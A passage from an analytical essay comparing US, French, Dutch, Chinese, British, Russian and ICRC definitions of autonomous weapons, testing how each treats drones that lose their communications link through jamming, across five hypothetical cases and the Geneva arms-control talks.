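The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence, and it mentions jamming only in the glossary, as a cause of failure. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, then the responsible official, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Scharre went through the new text paragraph by paragraph and did not mention the deletion.

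The drafters may have thought the 2012 lost-communications rule was redundant. The new version of the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone that searches for targets once jammed has such a mode, regardless of what activates it. This wording is broader than the 2012 rule in some respects, because it also applies to weapons on crewed aircraft and to modes unrelated to a lost link.

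The 2023 wording is narrower in one respect that matters for jamming. The 2012 sentence required designers to prevent the weapon from attacking a target nobody had selected if communications failed, whereas the 2023 exemption depends on what the weapon's makers intend. A drone whose tracker sometimes jumps to the wrong vehicle has no intended autonomous mode, so it can qualify for the exemption even though it may attack something nobody selected.

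Another provision partly closes the gap by requiring weapons, in both versions, to finish their attacks within the time that commanders and operators intend. If they cannot, they must break off or get more input from an operator. A jammed weapon cannot get more input, so it would have to break off. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area, which Scharre reads as ruling out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time or space. However, the provision does not stop a jammed drone from choosing new targets inside its assigned area before its time runs out. Scharre also notes that the 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons will meet these requirements, while the 2023 version requires only that they "provide sufficient confidence".

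### The five cases under both versions

| Case | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| A, remote piloting | No senior review | No senior review |
| B, locked target | Allowed without senior review | Allowed without senior review |
| C, lost and regained target | Design must prevent attacks on unselected targets after the link fails | No senior review if the makers intend it to hit only selected targets |
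| D, search after jamming | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |
| E, no link from launch | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |

Case A may fall outside the directive. Both versions exclude munitions that an operator guides by hand and give laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples. A one-way drone that a pilot steers to impact seems to fit that description.

In case B, the operator selected the vehicle before the link failed, and the drone's software then guides the drone to it. The directive lists "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. It has no separate rule for a selected vehicle that then drives into a village, so only the general limits on time and area and the duty to follow the law of war apply.

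Whether Case C complies with the rule depends on engineering and procedure. An engineer could program the drone to abandon the attack if it loses sight of the vehicle for more than a few seconds. After five seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second can be anywhere within 50 metres, a circle of 0.8 hectares. After a minute, the circle covers 113 hectares and may contain many similar vehicles. The operator can help by marking only vehicles with nothing similar nearby, much as a missile crew checks for other ships. The operator could also select a whole convoy, and the drone could then lose sight of one lorry and strike another in the convoy without breaking the rule.

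If a drone hits the wrong vehicle, the directive calls this an "unintended engagement", which designers must make less likely. It gives no maximum rate, whereas the land mine protocol put its failure rates in the treaty itself. In the 2023 glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

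Cases B and C also differ legally. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the directive's semi-autonomous category to describe an attack on a target the operator chose in advance. The operator must verify that target before sending the weapon. When a weapon has to find its own target within a category, Sari argues, the duty to verify continues until the weapon has found the particular object. On that reasoning, if a drone loses a vehicle and picks out a possible match, the match must be verified even though the operator had already verified the original vehicle.

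The 2012 sentence was meant to cover case D, but "specific target group" was undefined, so a manufacturer could have argued that the operator had "previously selected" all vehicles of a given type. The 2023 glossary rules out that argument, which was the lost-communications sentence's main weakness, but the Pentagon removed the sentence in the same revision. Under the 2023 text, the drone in case D needs approval because it has an autonomous mode, even if no enemy ever jams it.

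The munition in case E is autonomous from launch under both versions of the directive. It would not need senior review if it disrupted enemy radars electronically without destroying them, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

### The senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

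Before development, the reviewers check that the weapon's design keeps its attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check for a plan to test the weapon against an enemy's likely countermeasures, and the weapon needs a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, tests must have shown that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly, and the weapon needs a full legal review.

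The Department of Defense requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. A software update that gave a remotely piloted drone a search mode would also require a review, since the drone would become an autonomous weapon. Commanders in the field may not make such a change without approval. Testers must examine each new "operating state" of a weapon, which would presumably include the state a drone enters when it loses its link.

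The exemptions from senior review mostly cover defensive weapons. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they attack equipment and not people. The 2012 version covered only local defence, with troops at the site or on board. The 2023 version also exempts networked defences in which the weapon is away from the site or vehicle it defends, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Scharre notes that the 2012 requirement put people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

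The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop even after a failure, and its definition of failure covers jamming. Together, these definitions suggest that a remote supervisor needs a way to stop the weapon during jamming, such as a buried cable. But this requirement is not explicit, and a military service could argue that a normal radio link is enough.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request it, and the waiver clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review. The military services still have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews, and the clause does not mention that duty.

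A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, Breaking Defense reported. Either the services were not building such weapons or they were keeping their designs within the exemptions. The 2023 version requires officials to document why a weapon needs no senior approval, which should make the second possibility easier to check.

### Why "human judgment" does not mean approving each strike

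The US directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require that judgment for each target. Officials and commentators often say US policy requires a human in the loop, but the text supports Horowitz, who has called this a myth.

A commander might exercise that judgment by confirming that only enemy radars are transmitting in an area, then sending a munition to attack them for the next 20 minutes without anyone approving each strike. If the directive required approval for each strike, the senior review would be pointless because every autonomous weapon would fail it. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

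So losing the link in case D would not in itself breach the requirement. The reviewers could decide that the commander exercised enough judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of vehicle. They could also decide the opposite if the area were full of civilian traffic. The wording's flexibility helps explain why the United States has been comfortable using the same phrase in the Geneva talks.

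### The argument over intended use

Gubrud (2015) objected that the directive gives a green light to any weapon that fits the semi-autonomous label, including weapons intended to kill people. Such weapons avoid the senior review, yet the label depends on what their owners intend and, for homing missiles, on whether crews follow the right procedures. The weapon itself may be physically no different from an autonomous one. The arms-control analyst Michael Klare made a related complaint to Breaking Defense (2023), arguing that the rewritten review's clearer procedure gives developers a green light.

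The argument for some flexibility in the directive is that it covers many kinds of weapons. Scharre points out that how people use an autonomous weapon can affect whether it is safe and even lawful, so reviewers should consider the weapon together with its intended use. He also welcomes the freedom that the 2023 version gives testers to choose their methods, since the technology is changing quickly. A list of forbidden seekers or algorithms written in 2012 would probably have been out of date within a few years.

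Intention is also easier to establish inside one government than between rivals. The Pentagon writes the requirements for its own weapons and can read the contractor's design documents, which a foreign inspector could not. The definition is therefore more workable in a directive than it would be in a treaty. But the service that decides whether its weapon is semi-autonomous usually also wants it soon.

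An operator can follow a procedure only while the link works, so once it is jammed, the outcome depends on the system's design. The 2012 sentence accounted for this by placing the duty on designers, and it let them decide how to meet it. The need for flexibility is therefore a weak reason to drop the sentence, though it is a good reason not to specify how a tracker must work.

### The 2026 order to revise, and the bills in Congress

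On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the new version should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that assigns targets to drones, because that software may come to make the decisions that matter. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favoured a more limited update.

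The CSIS proposal would bring more systems under review, but it would not settle what happens under jamming. If a command centre's software picks a target and sends a drone after it, the drone still needs instructions for when it loses contact with the command centre. The definition would also have to specify whether a target selected by software counts as "selected by an operator". Under the 2023 glossary it does not, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

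The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met it, and the latest known public version of the directive is still the one from January 2023.

Congress has considered turning parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. It would also require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa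 Slotkin, Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced other bills on military AI around the same time, and the committee included substantial parts of Kelly's in its draft.

The provisions that the Arms Control Association describes do not include the 2012 rule on lost communications. The nearest provision requires fail-safe mechanisms. Because a jammed operator has no manual control, a fail-safe would have to work on board the drone, for instance by ending the attack when the link fails. If it ended every attack, it would rule out case B as well as case D, which the 2012 rule did not. A requirement that operators be able to stop a weapon would also be difficult to reconcile with the munition in case E, unless lawmakers exempted it or its makers added a link.

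In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include such protections in the defence bill. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was not yet law when it appeared in draft on 8 December. The 2012 lost-communications rule is therefore in neither the January 2023 directive nor any statute.

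## Definitions by broken link or by no way to stop the attack, 2011 to 2022

The US directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. Between 2011 and 2022, several other governments chose narrower tests. France reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for weapons with no link to anyone, and the definition by Dutch advisers referred to attacks that nobody can stop. China listed five characteristics, Britain required a machine that understands what its commander wants, and Russia excluded munitions. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve official definitions and argues that states can hardly identify what to ban, let alone enforce a ban, while they define the term differently.

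### No link to the chain of command

France defined LAWS in a paper for the 2016 Geneva talks. As Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, a LAWS implies "a total absence of human supervision", which France explained as "absolutely no link (communication or control) with the military chain of command". The weapon's platform would move, adapt to its surroundings and fire a bullet, missile or bomb without anyone intervening or approving. France expected such a weapon to learn, because nobody could program a response to every situation in a city. It might then choose targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set.

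France described these as future systems. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk 2017), a survey of European positions, quotes two exclusions from the same French paper. Existing automatic systems were not LAWS, and neither were remotely operated or supervised weapons, because an operator remains involved "in particular during the targeting and firing phases".

The French definition required both kinds of link named in its brackets to be absent, which matters when jamming is only partial. A drone that can still send video but can no longer receive commands falls outside the definition, even if it attacks a vehicle that nobody chose.

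The French definition also describes a platform that fires a weapon, which fits an aircraft carrying missiles better than a one-way drone that is itself the weapon. On a strict reading, most of the drones in the five cases would fall outside the definition regardless of their radio links.

### Two readings of "no link"

The French wording does not make clear whether the weapon must be built without a link or need only lack one when it attacks.

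On the design reading, a weapon has no link only if its makers gave it none, so jamming does not change its classification. The drones in cases A to D all have radios, so none of them is a LAWS, whatever they do after the radio fails. The munition in case E meets the no-link condition, but France excluded existing automatic systems, and the Harpy was already in service in 2016.

Most of the French paper supports the design reading. France wrote about a type of weapon and what its platform "would be capable of". It stated that this type did not exist yet, although weapons that attack with no working link, such as fire-and-forget missiles, already did. But France excluded remotely operated weapons because an operator takes part in targeting and firing, and in case D that reason no longer applies once the link fails.

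On the moment-of-attack reading, a weapon meets the definition if it has no link when it strikes. Case A stays outside the definition because the attack ends when the link is lost. In cases B, C and D the drone strikes without a link, so an enemy can turn an ordinary drone into a prohibited weapon in mid-flight by jamming it. As with any test based on use, nobody could know before launch whether this would happen. The enemy could also jam the drone deliberately to put the attacker in breach of a treaty.

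A drone's status could also change several times in one flight. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second lost its signal behind a hill for four seconds, it would meet the link test for 100 metres and then stop meeting it, even though its behaviour had not changed.

One advantage of the moment-of-attack reading is that a ban based on it would require armies to build drones that break off their attack when they lose their link, much as the Hague rules required drifting mines to disarm themselves. The drawback is that the ban would forbid the strike in case B as well as the one in case D, and would cover torpedoes and homing missiles unless the exclusion for existing systems applied to them.

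### A link that works only in peacetime

The design reading is easier to apply, but a manufacturer can get around it with a cheap radio. If the makers of the munition in case E added a receiver for an abort command, the operator could call off the attack every time on a test range. In war, the munition would lose the signal before reaching the target and attack whatever it found, as it did without the receiver. But because it was designed with a link, the French definition could no longer cover it.

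The geometry of an attack makes this likely. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator transmits at 1 watt and a jammer near the target at 10 watts, with similar antennas and a clear line of sight to the drone. When the drone is 2 kilometres from the operator and 20 from the jammer, the operator's signal arrives ten times as strong as the jammer's. When it is 20 kilometres from the operator and 2 from the jammer, the jammer's signal arrives 1,000 times as strong as the operator's (10 × (20/2)² = 1,000). Directional antennas and frequency hopping help, but the link is still weakest close to the target, where the weapon selects what to attack.

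A drafter could require the link to withstand the jamming its users should expect. Inspectors would then have to know how powerful an enemy's jammers are and how well the link resists them, and armies keep both secret. A link that met the requirement could also fail it once the enemy bought a better jammer.

### France replaces the link with the mission

By 2019 France was using a different test. In Geneva that August, it described LAWS as systems that could define or alter the framework of their mission without human validation and use lethal force without any human control or oversight. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), written for the French defence ministry, records this position.

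France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) then separated "fully" from "partially" autonomous lethal weapons. A fully autonomous weapon acts unsupervised and independently of a chain of command, setting its own objectives or changing its programme or mission framework without a human's approval. A partially autonomous weapon can identify and attack targets itself, but only within a framework that commanders have set. France proposed that states give up fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones.

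The French test survives jamming because it no longer depends on who can reach the weapon. The extent and timing of the jamming hardly matter. If the programmers of the drone in case D included the search mode and a commander approved its use, the drone stays within its mission when it begins to search. The munition in case E also stays within its framework. Both are partially autonomous, and France would allow them under national rules.

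It may also be a test that no machine can meet. The Defence Ethics Committee pointed out that people write the rules behind any software, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". It noted that some experts for this reason consider a system that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms. The committee argued that the boundary should rest partly on technical safeguards and design, not only on whether people use the weapon properly. It also accepted that, in exceptional cases, overriding a weapon's specifications might bring a military advantage that commanders would find acceptable.

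In a July 2020 report, two members of France's parliament defined LAWS more broadly, as weapons "capable of choosing and engaging a target on their own" without human intervention in a changing environment. That definition would cover cases D and E, and probably case C, whether or not the link works.

### An attack that nobody can stop

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), two councils advising the Dutch government defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, without human intervention, after a human decides to deploy it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". Kayser and Denk found that Dutch policy followed the report.

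A weapon is autonomous only if both parts of the definition apply. Nobody can stop the jammed drone in case B, but an operator chose the vehicle, so it is not autonomous. The Goalkeeper, a rapid-firing gun that protects Dutch frigates, can choose its own targets, but its crew can switch it off, so it is not autonomous either. The councils admitted that the crew may only be able to shut the system down after an engagement, too late to prevent a mistake. A weapon therefore counts as stoppable even if the person in charge would usually be too late.

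The Harpy meets both conditions, and the councils used it as their example. Of the five national definitions, theirs most clearly covers a weapon that armies already had. The councils did not consider such weapons unlawful in themselves. People still chose the type of target, the area and the duration, which the councils called control in the "wider loop" of planning an attack. The councils also listed the ability to work where communication is difficult as a military advantage.

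Because of the phrase "on the understanding that", the definition depends on what the commander understood when deciding to deploy the weapon. Suppose a commander sends the drone in case D over an area where nobody has reported jamming, and the enemy switches on a jammer for the first time. The commander did not deploy the drone on the understanding that the attack could not be stopped. If the same commander sends it towards a front where jamming cuts most links, the definition arguably applies, even though the two flights could be identical except for what the commander knew beforehand.

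This is fairer to commanders than the moment-of-attack reading of the French text, since they can know before launch whether the definition applies. But an investigator would have to prove what a commander knew, and a commander who avoided asking about jamming would have a better defence than one who asked. The peacetime radio is a problem here too, because if an abort command that works on the test range is enough to make an attack stoppable, the makers of a munition like the Harpy can take it out of the definition by adding such a command.

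The Dutch report described weapons with a human in the loop less carefully. It included weapons that attack "specific types of targets" a human has selected, whereas Scharre and Horowitz, whose scheme the councils cited, had written of specific groups of targets. If choosing a type were enough, the Harpy would have a human in the loop, but the councils placed it out of the loop a page later, so they probably did not intend the broader wording.

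### China's five characteristics

China's position paper of April 2018, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, gave LAWS five basic characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and means;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task";
- "impossibility for termination" once the device has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
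- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China wrote that the characteristics should "include but not be limited to" these five. Each characteristic is a condition a weapon must meet, so adding a sixth would narrow the definition, although such wording usually broadens a list.

The words "entire process" settle the question of timing that France left open by requiring that human control be absent throughout the task. In cases B, C and D an operator controlled the drone for part of its task, so the drone does not meet this condition even if jamming cuts the link halfway through. The munition in case E may have no human control after launch and no way to terminate it, but it lacks the fourth and fifth characteristics because it attacks only emitters in its library and does not learn.

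The fourth characteristic alone would exclude almost every weapon from the definition. A weapon that kills regardless of its targets is indiscriminate, and IHL already forbids using it. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics would therefore apply only to weapons that no army could lawfully use.

This affects how to interpret China's support for a ban. In 2016 China called for a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the one against blinding lasers, but Lawfare noted that the April 2018 paper no longer did so. Days later, the Chinese delegation told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. In 2011 the People's Liberation Army had used a much broader definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard also quote. It described a weapon that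 uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That definition would cover case D and possibly the tracker in case B.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used almost the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and suggested a treaty prohibiting weapons with all five. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous but had to remain under human control, and people had to be able to suspend them "at any time".

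Many weapons fit neither description. The drone in case D is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it while the enemy is jamming it, but it lacks several of the features that would make it unacceptable. The same is true of the munition in case E. Read literally, "at any time" rules out even the drone in case B, which nobody can suspend in the last 30 seconds of its flight. If the phrase only describes the design, any weapon with a radio is allowed.

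The gap is more awkward because China's 2022 paper says autonomy is mainly meant to reduce dependence on people and external resources and improve survival on the battlefield. Depending less on outside signals makes a weapon useful under jamming but also difficult to suspend. China left each state to decide how to regulate acceptable weapons, so each could choose the reading that suited it.

### Britain's test of understanding

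The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine guide to uncrewed aircraft, defined an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and did not make the link part of its test. Such a system would decide for itself how to achieve what its commander wanted. An automated system, by contrast, follows rules people have set, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

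The ministry required a human level of situational understanding for autonomy, and concluded that no uncrewed aircraft in service or development met that standard. It classed a machine that followed rules, even very complex ones, as only automated. Its examples of automation included recognising targets and giving a pre-programmed response to the loss of a communications link. The drone in case D does both, so by the British definition it is automated before and after jamming.

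A footnote classified any system designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to be recovered as a smart weapon. This put most one-way drones outside the category of uncrewed aircraft. The ministry still required a legal review of each new weapon, whether or not anyone called it autonomous.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-30.2* replaced the 2011 guide. Kayser and Denk quote the 2017 edition's definition, which still required an understanding of intent. They also quote the British view that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist" and that existing highly automated weapons should stay out of the discussion.

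In 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised Britain's definition for differing from those of other governments, most of which were based on human involvement. The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that the ministry was using "autonomous" in a non-technical sense connected with free will. He said that to a roboticist the word means only that a computer program controls a robot with sensors.

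The UK stopped using a definition when the Ministry of Defence withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with a general publication on air power. In 2023 a second Lords committee found that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapons and urged it to adopt one. The ministry refused in 2024. The government had earlier argued that the weapons did not exist, but part of the ministry's reason now was that a definition could become the starting point for a treaty restricting weapons Britain might need.

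### Russia's exclusion of munitions

In its working papers for the Group, Russia described a LAWS as an uncrewed technical means, other than munitions, that carries out missions without any operator involvement. If a one-way drone is a munition, the description excludes all five cases regardless of the link. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy are called munitions in both Russian and English.

The exclusion separates weapons that pose the same danger. Suppose two drones use the same camera and program to search a village for vehicles. One dives into the vehicle it finds, while the other drops a bomb on it and flies home. Only the drone that flies home could count as a LAWS. In the INF dispute, Russia had argued nearly the opposite, that reusable American drones were cruise missiles.

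For a reusable drone, the phrase "without any involvement" is unclear about timing in the same way as the French definition. If it refers to the whole mission, a drone that an operator steers for the first minute falls outside the definition. If it refers only to the attack, jamming can bring that drone within the definition. Russia was also reluctant to ban weapons in advance. In a passage that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, it argued that earlier bans on future weapons were no precedent because LAWS were a much more complex class, and one understood only approximately.

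### The definitions applied to the five cases

The French rows for 2016 apply only the link test, without the exclusion for existing systems. The Russian row treats one-way drones as munitions.

| Definition | A, remote piloting | B, locked target | C, lost and regained target | D, search after jamming | E, no link from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 2016, design reading | No | No | No | No | Yes |
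| France 2016, moment-of-attack reading | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France 2021, "fully" autonomous | No | No | No | No | No |
| Netherlands 2015 | No | No | If users expected jamming | If users expected jamming | Yes |
| China 2018 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Britain 2011 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No |

The definitions in four of the seven rows cover none of the cases. Jamming cannot change those results because the weapons were already outside the definitions.

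### Whether a definition that covers nothing is any use

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the French ethics committee, defended the narrow approach in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021). He argued that a weapon able to set its own rules would be unpredictable and therefore useless to a commander. Governments could agree to reject such weapons without confusing them with remotely operated or supervised ones. A narrow ban would also allow the guns and missiles that defend ships and bases, where the alternative may be to let an incoming missile hit. China similarly warned in 2022 that general prohibitions could weaken states' legitimate defences.

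In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the British campaign group Article 36 objected that Britain's pledge not to develop LAWS ruled out only weapons that nobody wanted. It argued that so futuristic a definition left the government free to pursue weapons already close to development. Taddeo and Blanchard add that such definitions draw attention away from the problems of existing weapons. In 2022 they also thought AI was very unlikely to gain the understanding that Britain's definition required. That forecast looks less secure now that language models can carry out complicated instructions, and a definition that once covered nothing could lead to disputes about what "understanding" means.

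Jeangène Vilmer raised the objection himself and called it a legitimate concern. He asked whether France was rejecting a category nobody had seriously considered in order to legitimise the more realistic category below it, partially autonomous weapons, which he says include the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Israeli Harop loitering munitions. He answered that these weapons also need strict conditions. The value of a narrow ban therefore depends largely on the rules that accompany it.

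Some of the French committee's conditions would affect jammed drones directly. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress, which would forbid the drone in case C from striking a different vehicle. The chain of command must also approve any new framework for the weapon's use, and it cannot do that over a jammed link. Jeangène Vilmer reports that the committee wanted mechanisms such as emergency deactivation or self-destruction in case a weapon loses communication. If these worked automatically, they would end the attacks in cases B, C and D. But in its guideline on human control, the committee asks for emergency deactivation only "if necessary", and its opinion was advice to a French minister that other states had no duty to follow.

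### Positions since 2022

France and the Netherlands have moved furthest from their original wording. In 2022 they joined five other European states in proposing to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. France (2024) again supported this "two-tier" approach, and France's *Working Paper* (2024) urged states to complete the Geneva process and agree on a framework. By then a broader idea of human control had replaced the missing link of 2016, although the category France wanted to ban remained narrow.

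In November 2025, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported further work by the Group (China 2025). None of the five governments blocked the Group's September 2026 report, which based its characterization on what a system can do, but Russia opposed formal negotiations two months later. Accepting the report did not require any of them to give up a national definition.

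## The turn to functions, and why no number was agreed, 2016 to 2023

The French, Chinese and British definitions covered almost no weapon in service. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists people caught up in war and promotes IHL, started instead from weapons that armies already had. In April 2016 it gave the Geneva talks a definition based on what a weapon does. ICRC (2016) defined an autonomous weapon as one with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention.

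### Selecting and applying force

The ICRC defined "selecting" a target to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and "attacking" to include damaging or neutralising it as well as destroying it. The ICRC wanted governments to study weapons in use, work out what made some of them acceptable and apply the lessons to new ones. Some participants preferred to call existing weapons "highly automated" and keep "autonomous" for more advanced ones. The ICRC answered that many experts saw no clear technical difference between the two, and that both raised the same main legal and ethical questions.

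Five years later the ICRC (2021) shortened the definition to weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". In its account, a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect something, and its software compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore doesn't choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will hit it. The ICRC suggested judging whether a weapon is autonomous by whether a person chooses the specific target.

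Neither version mentions a communications link, because a link does not determine what triggers the strike. A ship's gun in automatic mode fires when its radar detects an incoming missile, whether or not a sailor is watching, and the ICRC counts it as autonomous. If an officer picks out a building and a missile flies to it without a link, the missile is not autonomous, because a person chose the target.

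The ICRC discussed communications elsewhere in its argument. Its 2021 paper lists the ability to continue an attack under jamming among the reasons armies want autonomous weapons. It also recommends rules for the autonomous weapons that states do not ban, including effective supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". Jamming could put an army in breach of those rules without changing how the weapon is classified.

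### "Can select" or "select"

The 2016 definition covers a weapon that "can" select and attack targets. The 2021 version and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) omit "can", but the ICRC (2026) used it again in March. Including the word makes the definition a test of capability, while omitting it seems to make the definition depend on how the weapon is working at the time.

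The 2021 paper illustrates the difference with sentry guns at certain borders, which already select human targets but need a soldier to authorise each shot. The ICRC treated these as remote-controlled weapons that could become autonomous through "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine". A change of doctrine alters nothing in the gun, so if that is enough to make it autonomous, the gun already had the ability, and a strict reading of "can" would include it from the start.

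Case A is outside every version of the definition, since the operator chooses the target and steers to impact. Case B was less certain in 2016, because the ICRC listed tracking as part of selection and the drone in case B tracks the vehicle by itself. The 2025 paper excludes case B, stating that autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not in itself make a weapon autonomous. "Pre-defined" has to mean a particular vehicle, because if it could mean a model of vehicle, every weapon with a target profile would escape the definition.

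In case C, the drone starts with an image of one particular vehicle. Once it accepts whatever matches best, several vehicles could fit that image, so the image works as a general profile. A person chose the target only if the drone strikes the original vehicle. The answer to the ICRC's 2021 question therefore depends on which vehicle the drone strikes, even though its program is the same, and the operator cannot know the answer beforehand. Under the 2016 wording, the drone is autonomous either way.

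The drone in case D is autonomous under every version once it begins to search. While the link works, it is autonomous only under the wording with "can". The 2025 paper comes close by including weapons that "have modes" of this kind. The munition in case E is autonomous throughout, and the ICRC gives loitering weapons used against radars as an example.

### Twelve definitions compared

The ICRC's 2016 definition is one of twelve that Taddeo and Blanchard compared. Of the other eleven, ten came from states and one from NATO. Four features recurred across the twelve: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of the weapon.

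The definitions diverged on all four points. Only France and China mentioned learning. Canada, Israel, Germany and Britain did not state any purpose, such as attacking targets. Germany required that the weapon "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about its use. Israel's text was more a warning against describing weapons as "deciding" anything than a definition. Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of time and space, but gave no numbers for those limits.

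Governments that agreed on a word could still differ about what it covered. Taddeo and Blanchard repeat the political scientist Heather Roff's criticism that it is unclear whether "select" in the US definition includes detecting the target. The machine does far less if a person detects the target. The ICRC had avoided this problem by listing detection as part of selection.

Taddeo and Blanchard's main objection is that some governments, including France's, confused autonomy with a lack of control. A machine may be able to work entirely by itself while a person still supervises it. This distinction makes jamming easier to describe, because jamming removes only the control.

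Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition covers a system that adjusts its internal state to pursue a goal and can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention. It applies with or without human control. The word "or" makes it broader than the ICRC's. The drone in case B attacks without intervention after the link fails, so it arguably qualifies even though an operator chose the target. But the definition is narrower in excluding land mines, which Taddeo and Blanchard class as automatic because they react to a footstep and pursue no goal. The ICRC's 2025 paper counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

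### What the Geneva group agreed

The GGE moved towards describing autonomous weapons by their functions, but did not adopt a definition. An annex to the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), submitted by Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, collects the Group's agreed conclusions. In 2018 the Group accepted that a working definition should not prejudge policy, and that purely technical features might not be enough to characterise these weapons. In 2019 it agreed that the role of autonomous functions in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" was among the weapons' essential characteristics.

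That was progress, because it directed attention to the attack and away from whether a machine could learn or understand. But "among" left room for other characteristics, and "or" left open whether one autonomous function was enough. Governments could accept the sentence whether they wanted a narrow definition or a broad one.

The Group could not agree on a substantive report in 2021. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attributed much of the failure to Russia, India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The Group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) contains no definition of autonomous weapons. Its main new conclusion was that states are internationally responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

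In May 2023 the Chair, the Brazilian diplomat Flávio Soares Damico, proposed a functional definition covering weapons able to "identify, select, track and apply force to targets" without anyone intervening after activation. The definition was dropped. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* says China objected that the wording was not clear enough, and Russia that the Group had not discussed it sufficiently.

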